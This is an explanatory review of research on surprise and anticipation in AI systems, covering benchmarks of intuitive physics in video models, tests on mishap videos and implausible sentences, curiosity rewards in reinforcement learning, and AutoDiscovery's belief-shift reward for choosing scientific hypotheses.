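*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a model that predicts features of a video instead of its pixels. The test used three collections of paired videos, with one physically impossible video in each pair. An answer was correct if the impossible video had the higher prediction error, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels stayed close to chance, as did two language models that accept video. A V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys.

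The researchers also tested untrained networks, whose settings were random. These should score 50%, but on GRASP's videos about whether objects need support, they averaged 58%. Some pairs therefore differed in ways that a network could pick up without having learned any physics. (V-JEPA scored 98% on the same videos, so this bias explains little of its success there.)

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos, each about ten seconds long. It covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick obstacle on it.

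| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |

With this design, a model cannot succeed just because one kind of movement is harder for it to predict. If its error is always higher when the ball changes course, it gets exactly half the pairs right.

Three people rated each video after watching ten ordinary ones, and the majority rating counted as the human answer. Meta keeps the answers to a held-out set of 344 videos private. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, developers can learn their model's accuracy on that set only by submitting its answers.

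| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |

The models' scores on the main set are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. The held-out set is a fairer test, but it has only 172 pairs, so someone guessing would score at least V-JEPA 2's 56.4% about one time in 18.

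Research from 2026 has not found much more physical knowledge inside such models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell possible from impossible videos using the models' internal features. This should be easier than the original test, since the classifiers learn from labelled examples. Accuracy on IntPhys 2 was between about 55% and 68% for every model, including several video generators. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) reported 58% for a large V-JEPA 2 using a similar method. The same features could be used to identify how the researchers had altered a video's appearance with 98% accuracy. Neither paper tested the largest commercial models of late 2026, which could score higher on IntPhys 2.

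### What raises the prediction error

Hristov and colleagues also asked whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error measures physical surprise. They made videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

| Below the sphere | Impossible outcome | Outcome with the higher average error |
|---|---|---|
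| Solid platform | Falling through | Stopping |
| Opening | Stopping in mid-air | Stopping |

V-JEPA 2's error was higher for stopping with both the opening and the platform. A test that used only the opening would therefore have suggested that the model had learned that unsupported objects fall, while a test that used only the platform would have suggested the opposite.

A robot or security camera records only one version of an event, so it can't compare two versions and would need to raise an alarm when the error exceeds a fixed threshold. Hristov and colleagues set such a threshold using separate videos, then tested it on new ones. The threshold correctly classified 81% of the videos with an opening but only 27% of those with a platform. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the videos of possible events, including every one in which the sphere came to rest on the platform.

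Changes unrelated to physics also affected the error. In videos of ordinary physical interactions, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, and replacing a clip with a single repeated frame raised it. A frozen video breaks no physical law, but it may be unlike most of the model's training footage, in which case the higher error would reflect novelty.

Even when the impossible video has the higher error, the extra error may come from a part of the picture unrelated to the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when the two videos in each pair began to differ, then compared the errors only there. They tested 150 pairs with a V-JEPA model trained on footage from cameras worn by young children.

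| | Correct at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over the whole video | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole video | 24 | 60 |

By the usual score, which covers the whole video, the model got 66 pairs right. In 19 of them, the error at the violation was higher for the possible video, so the model got the right answer because of something elsewhere in the scene. This was an early version of a small model, and it did no better than guessing by either measure. Scoring only the error at the violation can raise or lower the result. On one set of videos about continuous movement, it took a much larger V-JEPA model from about 68% to 73% and another small one from about 80% to 54%.

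A test of forecasting has to stop before the outcome. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 simulated scenes of objects falling, rolling and colliding. People and models had to predict from about a second and a half of video whether two particular objects would touch. A classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's features was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people.

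The classifier and the human group were often right about different scenes. The majority answer from eight versions of the classifier differed from the human majority on 26% of scenes, whereas two randomly chosen halves of the human group differed on only 5%. The classifier was right on 76% of scenes with linked objects, compared with 64% for people, but on 58% of scenes with falling dominoes, compared with 69% for people. The scenes all had ordinary physical outcomes, so the near-human score doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 can forecast an unusual one.

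### Videos of mishaps

Accidents are a more practical test than impossible events because they do happen. *Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) introduces BlackSwanSuite, a test built from 1,655 short YouTube "fail" videos. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used 1,600 YouTube fail videos to show AI models struggle*, 24% of the videos show traffic accidents, 24% children's mishaps and 16% pool accidents. In one video, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree, and the ornaments fly towards a woman. Few of these events have effects large enough to count as black swans in Taleb's sense.

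The researchers divided each video into the lead-up, the mishap and the aftermath, and set three tasks:

- **Forecaster:** watch the lead-up and write what will happen next.
- **Detective:** watch the lead-up and aftermath, then work out what happened in between.
- **Reporter:** watch the whole video and identify what happened.

The Detective and Reporter tasks each include three-option multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score 33%, and yes-or-no questions about whether an earlier guess still holds. A human expert answered 150 questions of each kind.

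| | Detective, multiple choice | Detective, yes or no | Reporter, multiple choice | Reporter, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 90.0% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 62.4% | 79.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7% | 63.2% | 71.0% | 52.9% |
| LLaVA-Video | 55.9% | 59.3% | 69.6% | 55.1% |

These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the table doesn't show how well current models do. CogVL's *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026) invited teams to enter newer systems between February and 15 April 2026. Under the rules in CogVL's *BlackSwan Challenge*, the contest uses only the multiple-choice questions, and the test answers stay hidden. Scores from that test would allow a fair comparison with the 2024 models.

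Part of the 2024 models' difficulty was recognizing what the videos showed. On a sample of 150 Detective questions, LLaVA-Video's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 65.0% when Chinchure and colleagues added human descriptions of the lead-up and aftermath. It reached 68.6% when they also added human descriptions of what had changed between the two. That was still about 20 percentage points below the human expert, a gap that better visual perception alone might not close.

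Familiar patterns also misled the models. Shown a video of a garbage truck dropping a tree, GPT-4o reasoned that garbage trucks pick things up and chose the wrong explanation. Its accuracy was 57% on questions about events that human annotators had failed to guess from the lead-up and aftermath, compared with 67% on the rest.

The Detective and Reporter tasks test whether a model can explain or recognise a mishap after it has happened, which a model could do perfectly without having anticipated it. Only the Forecaster task requires a prediction, and its grading does not check whether the prediction came true. Two automatic measures compared the models' answers with guesses that people had written after seeing only the same lead-up. If those people all guessed that the man would hit the woman with the pillow, a model that guessed the same would score well, and one that correctly predicted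 flying ornaments might score badly. Human raters, who also judged how well an answer fitted the lead-up, gave GPT-4o's predictions 3.7 out of 5 for correctness and people's predictions 3.4.

Another problem is that every video was chosen because something goes wrong in it, so anyone who knows this will expect a mishap. A model that predicted an accident in every video would never be penalized for a false alarm, just as forecasters would not be if they were graded only on disasters that happened. A better test of anticipation would also include videos that begin the same way but end uneventfully, and would have the model estimate the probability of a mishap before seeing each ending.

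### Revising a first guess

The yes-or-no questions are meant to test whether a model gives up a belief when new evidence contradicts it. GPT-4o did worst on these, scoring 60% after seeing the whole video. The Decoder concluded that AI models do not revise their beliefs even after seeing what happened.

The scores don't quite support that conclusion, because the guesses in these questions came from human annotators, and GPT-4o had to decide whether they fitted the video. A low score shows that it was bad at checking those guesses, which could be due to poor vision. It doesn't show that GPT-4o stuck to a guess of its own.

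To measure revision, researchers would have to record a model's own guess, show it the rest of the video and ask again. Final accuracy alone would not be enough. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 videos. The first guesses correctly on 60 and never changes its answer. The second guesses correctly on only 20, but corrects 40 of its 80 mistakes after seeing the full video. Both finish with 60 correct answers, although the first is better at forecasting and the second is better at revising. Researchers would also need to count the correct guesses that a model abandons, because a model that changes every answer has not learned from the evidence.

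### Impossible and merely unlikely sentences

Changing a single word in a sentence can turn a possible event into an impossible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor", with five different endings.

| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the rest of the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
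| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guest | Yes | No | No |
| Medication | No | No | Yes |
| Stamp | No | No | No |

Earlier tests mostly compared endings like "doctor" and "stamp" for a sentence about who discovered a cure. A model could pass those by preferring familiar events or related words, without distinguishing the possible from the impossible. Michaelov and colleagues therefore also compared "guest" with "medication", because a guest is unlikely to discover a cure but could, while a medication can't discover anything. A model answered correctly if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability.

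One study tested 35 language models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. The models were good at ranking typical events above impossible ones, but less so when the word that made the event impossible was related to the rest of the sentence. In the hardest comparison, between possible sentences with unrelated words and impossible sentences with related ones, every model scored at or below 50%. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

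The result makes sense because a language model's probabilities estimate which words are likely to come next in a text, and medication appears far more often than guests in texts about cures. People also write about impossible events in jokes, fairy tales and psychology experiments, so a good model of text should give a sentence about a stamp making a discovery a small positive probability, even though a person who is certain that stamps can't make discoveries would give the event itself a probability of zero. Low surprisal therefore doesn't mean that a model would classify the event as possible.

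Michaelov and colleagues' results show that surprisal is an unreliable way to screen text for impossible events, especially when the text stays on topic. The researchers deliberately used base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions, so the results don't show whether a chatbot, if asked, would say that a stamp can discover a cure.

### Unpredictable but expected

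If a story begins "Mary is a surprising person" and then says that she was digging a hole, the reader expects something odd to follow, because otherwise there would be no reason to call her surprising. In earlier experiments, psychologists measured how long people took to read such stories. After this opening, people tended to find it easier to read that Mary was digging with a fork than with a shovel, although a shovel is the obvious tool.

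In *Unpredictable But Expected* (November 2026), Liu, Oh and Demberg looked for three effects in language models. Compared with "Mary is a boring person", the surprising opening should make "fork" easier to process and "shovel" harder. It should also make "fork" easier than "shovel", reversing the usual order.

The researchers first measured the surprisal of each word in nine models from the Llama and Qwen families. The surprising opening made "fork" less surprising, as it does for people. But in every model, and with all four kinds of opening tested, the obvious word still had lower surprisal on average than the odd one.

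Suppose, for example, that the surprising opening lowers the probability of "shovel" from 60% to 20% and spreads 70% equally over a hundred unusual tools. Together, the unusual tools are then more than three times as probable as "shovel". But each one, such as "fork", gets only 0.7%, so its surprisal is 7.2 bits, compared with 2.3 for "shovel". The phrase "an infestation of Congressmen" caused the same difficulty, because readers expected a pest but no particular one.

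Liu and colleagues then had the models complete the sentences. Completions were more varied and less typical after openings that implied something newsworthy would follow, which suggests that the models' predictions had shifted even though the surprisal of "fork" did not show the full effect. Finally, they asked reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, for explicit judgements. The judgements showed all three effects, but only when the opening gave an obvious cue, such as calling Mary surprising or saying that she was describing a dream. Subtler cues, such as the phrasing "What she was digging the hole with was…", gave inconsistent results.

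Liu and colleagues conclude that the models probably work out why an odd word is appropriate after reading it, rather than expecting it. People may do some of this too, since their reading times usually show the effect only at the end of the sentence. With the "What she was digging…" phrasing, however, the effect appears at the odd word itself.

Testing anticipation requires the total probability that the model gave to unusual tools before reading the next word, which is 70% in the example. This number is different from both the surprisal of "fork" and a judgment of the finished sentence. Calculating it requires a list of which tools count as unusual.

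## Research systems rewarded for surprising results

Developers of learning agents sometimes reward an agent for reaching outcomes it did not predict, so that it explores places it would otherwise ignore. More recently, researchers have used the same idea to choose which scientific hypotheses a program should test. In both cases, a result counts as unexpected if it differs from what the program itself predicted. The program can't identify a particular surprising result in advance, but it can learn which kinds of action have often led to surprising results before.

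### The noisy television

If the only reward in a large maze is at the exit, an agent may wander for a long time before it gets any feedback. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 version of artificial curiosity gave the agent an extra reward equal to its prediction error. An unfamiliar room is hard to predict, so the agent earns a reward for entering it. As its predictions improve, the reward falls and the agent moves on. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents given only this kind of reward learned to play many Atari games.

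This reward fails if part of the environment is random. Suppose the agent finds a television that switches to a random picture whenever the agent presses a button. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that the prediction error is highest in front of the television and never falls, so the agent earns the most by staying there and pressing the button. The 2018 study tested this by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel. The agents learned much more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

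A reward for change in belief avoids this trap. Suppose the television shows a cat half the time and a dog the other half, and the agent initially considers every possible probability of a cat equally likely. It updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule after each picture. The table gives the two possible rewards for the next picture if half the pictures so far have been cats.

| Pictures seen so far | Surprisal of the next | Bayesian surprise of the next |
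|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

After n pictures, the Bayesian surprise of the next picture is roughly 0.72/n bits, because the agent learns less about the television from each one. Over the first 1,000 pictures, surprisal adds up to about 1,000 bits and Bayesian surprise to about five.

*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) supports this with simulations showing that a curiosity reward based on change in belief can resist noise better than one based on prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, and this reward also stops once there is nothing left to learn. Another approach makes the agent ignore anything it can't affect, but this fails if the agent has a remote control for the noisy TV.

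### How AutoDiscovery chooses what to test

AutoDiscovery applies a reward for change in belief to scientific data. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe the system, which they built at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Users give it a dataset and a description of the data, but no research question. It then repeats six steps:

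1. A language model proposes an analysis and a hypothesis about the result.
2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the yes answers.
3. The model writes Python code for the analysis, and the system runs it and has the model review the output.
4. The system asks the same question 30 more times, now with the results included.
5. The hypothesis earns a reward of 1 if the results moved the model's average belief across 50%, and 0 otherwise.
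6. A search program uses the rewards so far to choose which hypothesis to build on next.

If k is the number of yes answers before the analysis and m the number after it, the average beliefs are

belief before = (1 + k) / 32

belief after = (1 + k + m) / 62

For example, if the model answers yes 24 times before the analysis and 3 times after it, its belief falls from 78% to 45%, which counts as a surprise.

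The second formula includes the earlier answers because the model's answers tend to stop reflecting its initial belief once it is given new evidence. In one check, GPT-4o's initial belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 96%. After the researchers gave it 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its direct answers averaged 51%. Combining these with the earlier answers gave 74%.

The all-or-nothing reward is the same for a shift from 16 yes answers to 13 as for a shift from 29 to 0, although the first shift is small. In February 2026, the developers replaced this reward with one that grows with the size of the shift. They also replaced the yes-or-no answers with five levels of belief and let the model decline to comment, to distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence.

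The search program arranges the hypotheses in a tree, with follow-up hypotheses branching from earlier ones. It scores each branch by

surprises / tests + C × √(2 ln(tests in parent branch) / tests)

The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises. The second favours branches with few tests so far, and C sets its weight. Without the second term, the search could keep returning to a branch that did well early by luck.

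Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets covering subjects such as mortgages, freshwater fish and Alzheimer's disease, with 500 hypotheses for each dataset. Using GPT-4o, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler strategies, such as generating each hypothesis independently or always following the most successful branch. It was the best method on 17 of the 21 datasets. But with the reasoning model o4-mini, it did no better than always following the most successful branch.

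### Whether people are surprised too

Those gains are measured only by what surprised the language model. To find out whether people would also be surprised, the researchers used the online platform Prolific to recruit raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject. About 67% of the findings that surprised the model also surprised the raters. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was 11% to 21%.

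Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but many were not specialists in the subject of the data. The typical rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Raters who knew the field well were surprised by 62% of the findings, and those who knew little about it by 64%. (The overall 67% is higher than the figure for any level of familiarity, so the researchers presumably calculated it differently.)

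The survey asked raters how strongly they believed each hypothesis, not whether the result surprised them, so the 67% probably counts cases where their belief disagreed with the analysis. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were hypotheses the model had believed but the analysis did not support. A search could produce many of these by proposing claims that sound right but are too specific for the data to confirm. People would tend to believe such claims too, so their agreement with the model is only weak evidence that the findings are discoveries.

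### Surprises from ignorance and error

The model's belief can also shift because it didn't know something every specialist knows, because the data are wrong, or because the code has a bug. Each of these shifts earns the same reward as a discovery. Suppose 2% of 500 analyses contain an error that reverses the result, and all ten surprise the model. If 40% of the sound analyses also surprise it, about one surprise in 20 comes from an error. If only 5% of the sound analyses do, errors cause 29% of the surprises. The search may then build on those errors, because it returns to branches that have produced surprises.

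*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a real error of this kind in another system, which tests hypotheses about genes. The system needed to group genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. Instead, it grouped them by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. Auditing programs later found the mistake, which undermined the conclusion of that round of research.

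AutoDiscovery has several safeguards against such errors. The model gets up to six attempts to write working code, and a separate review checks whether the code carried out the plan. If it did not, the system can revise the experiment once. Another program groups duplicate hypotheses, and human checkers agreed with its decisions on about 91% of the pairs they examined. The researchers checked 175 analyses from one dataset and judged that about 98% were valid tests and about 98% followed the plan. But they did not check surprising results separately, and errors are probably more common among those. The safeguards also can't reliably detect faulty data or findings that are already in textbooks. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding information from the scientific literature when measuring the model's beliefs.

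A system rewarded for changes in belief can keep earning rewards for the same finding unless its initial beliefs take earlier findings into account. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, found that AutoDiscovery left out earlier findings when it measured initial beliefs about each hypothesis, so several versions of one finding could each earn a reward. Neuroscience experts judged that earlier findings had largely implied 13 of 44 surprises in their field, and social scientists judged the same of 8 of 32 in theirs.

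In the follow-up, the researchers showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief. The average number of surprises in 200 tests fell from 85 to 53. Rewarding only the remaining surprises did not help the search find more of them, because the reward influenced only which branch the search chose. The search still picked a hypothesis from that branch at random.

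The researchers therefore changed how the system picked hypotheses. It now skipped hypotheses if earlier findings had substantially changed the model's belief in them, avoided near-duplicates, and preferred hypotheses unlike any it had tested. This produced 31% more of the remaining kind of surprise, or about 41 more in 500 tests. The same language model's beliefs guided the search and determined the score, so people might not find 31% more of the results surprising. The researchers also warn that the new method may skip earlier findings that deserve retesting when evidence conflicts.

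### Mutual information surprise

An observer that remembers everything can become too hard to surprise. If the television gets stuck on the cat after 1,000 pictures, the next cat changes the observer's belief by only about 0.0007 bits. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, call such an observer "stubborn". They argue that a single observation of the J particle, which lasted unusually long for its class, would hardly have changed beliefs based on many earlier particles. They also criticise surprisal because an improbable result may teach the observer nothing, as with the roll of the fair die. Both measures, they add, focus on single observations and have no lower threshold to signal that learning has stalled.

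They propose measuring how much a system's inputs reveal about its outputs, which is called mutual information:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(y | x) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. For a sensor, x might be its location and y the pollution it measures. In the television example, x is the button the agent presses and y is the picture. Knowing the button doesn't help predict the picture, so the mutual information is zero however long the agent watches.

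Mutual information surprise is the change in this estimate when m new observations join the n old ones. It counts as a surprise only if it falls outside the range

ln((n + m) / n) ± √(2m ln(2/ρ)) × ln(n + m) / (n + m)

ρ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ at 10%, the range is −0.25 to 0.62 in natural-log units. A result above the range suggests that the inputs have become more informative about the outputs, while one below it suggests that learning has stalled or noise has increased.

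Wang and colleagues first tested the measure on a program that received numbers and their last digits. The measure stayed within the range when the program explored new numbers under the same rule. It fell below the range when the program tested the number 7 a hundred times, and when random digits replaced the correct ones. It rose above the range when the rule changed for numbers over 30. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise did not distinguish these cases as clearly. However, the researchers designed these tests around changes that the measure should detect according to their theory.

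A second test used a simulated pollution map on which a new source appeared every 50 steps. Ten mobile sensors took readings at each step, and mutual information surprise determined when they explored more and when the program discarded old data. Adding it to four existing methods reduced their average error by 24% to 76%. The original methods still had larger errors when given 25 readings per step instead of ten. Part of the gain may come from discarding outdated readings, which the original methods did only when their memory was full. The researchers could have isolated this effect by comparing the new method with one that discards old readings on a fixed schedule.

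The measure also needs at least two new observations, so it could not respond to a single sighting of the J particle either.

### Surprising specialists and the literature

Several projects in 2026 judged automated findings by standards other than one model's change of belief. *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared AutoDiscovery with a new system on 40 datasets. A language model graded each claim on how well the evidence supported it and how much it added to a basic analysis. Two people with doctoral-level training checked a sample of the grades and mostly gave similar scores.

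| System | Claims | Well supported and valuable |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDiscovery | 387 | 9.3% |
| Ordinary coding agent | 381 | 12.3% |
| StatefulDiscovery | 261 | 24.5% |

Each system could run code only 40 times per dataset, far fewer than AutoDiscovery's usual 500 tests, and the comparison comes from the winning system's developers. Still, it suggests that rewarding surprise is not enough to produce valuable findings.

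One dataset concerned hurricanes and whether those with feminine names killed more people. AutoDiscovery's most surprising result was that it failed to confirm a U-shaped relationship between a storm's property damage and how feminine its name was. StatefulDiscovery looked for other explanations of the apparent link between names and deaths. It found that storms in the 1960s had only female names and that several were catastrophic. Chen and colleagues conclude that AutoDiscovery's reward measures a change in the model's belief, which does not necessarily change anyone's understanding of hurricanes.

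Surprise can also reflect how hard a result is to predict. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), AI agents proposed recipes for materials that conduct lithium. The recipes from an agent that looked for abnormal results had the highest average surprisal. The paper suggests this may be because small changes in a recipe can greatly change the material's conductivity.

*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) presents a method for finding research questions in the scientific literature. The method looks for contradictions between papers, claims that rest on a single source, and unexamined assumptions. The researchers test it on papers published before a cutoff date and compare its questions with later papers. This test doesn't rely on a model's opinion of what is surprising, but it could give no credit to a good question that no scientist pursued.

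Specialists can also check a surprising result against new evidence. Ai2 (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery found more immune activity than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors had long considered relatively "immune cold". The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which scientists had already studied extensively. Researchers from Ai2 and the health system Providence found the same pattern in a second group of patients, then found immune cells around tumours in laboratory samples. These findings are much stronger evidence of a discovery than a change in a model's belief, but they don't show that immunotherapy would help these patients.

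Publicised successes don't show how often AutoDiscovery's surprising findings are correct, because a success is more likely to be publicised than a failure. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May. To estimate the success rate, researchers would have to test a random sample of the surprising findings on new data.
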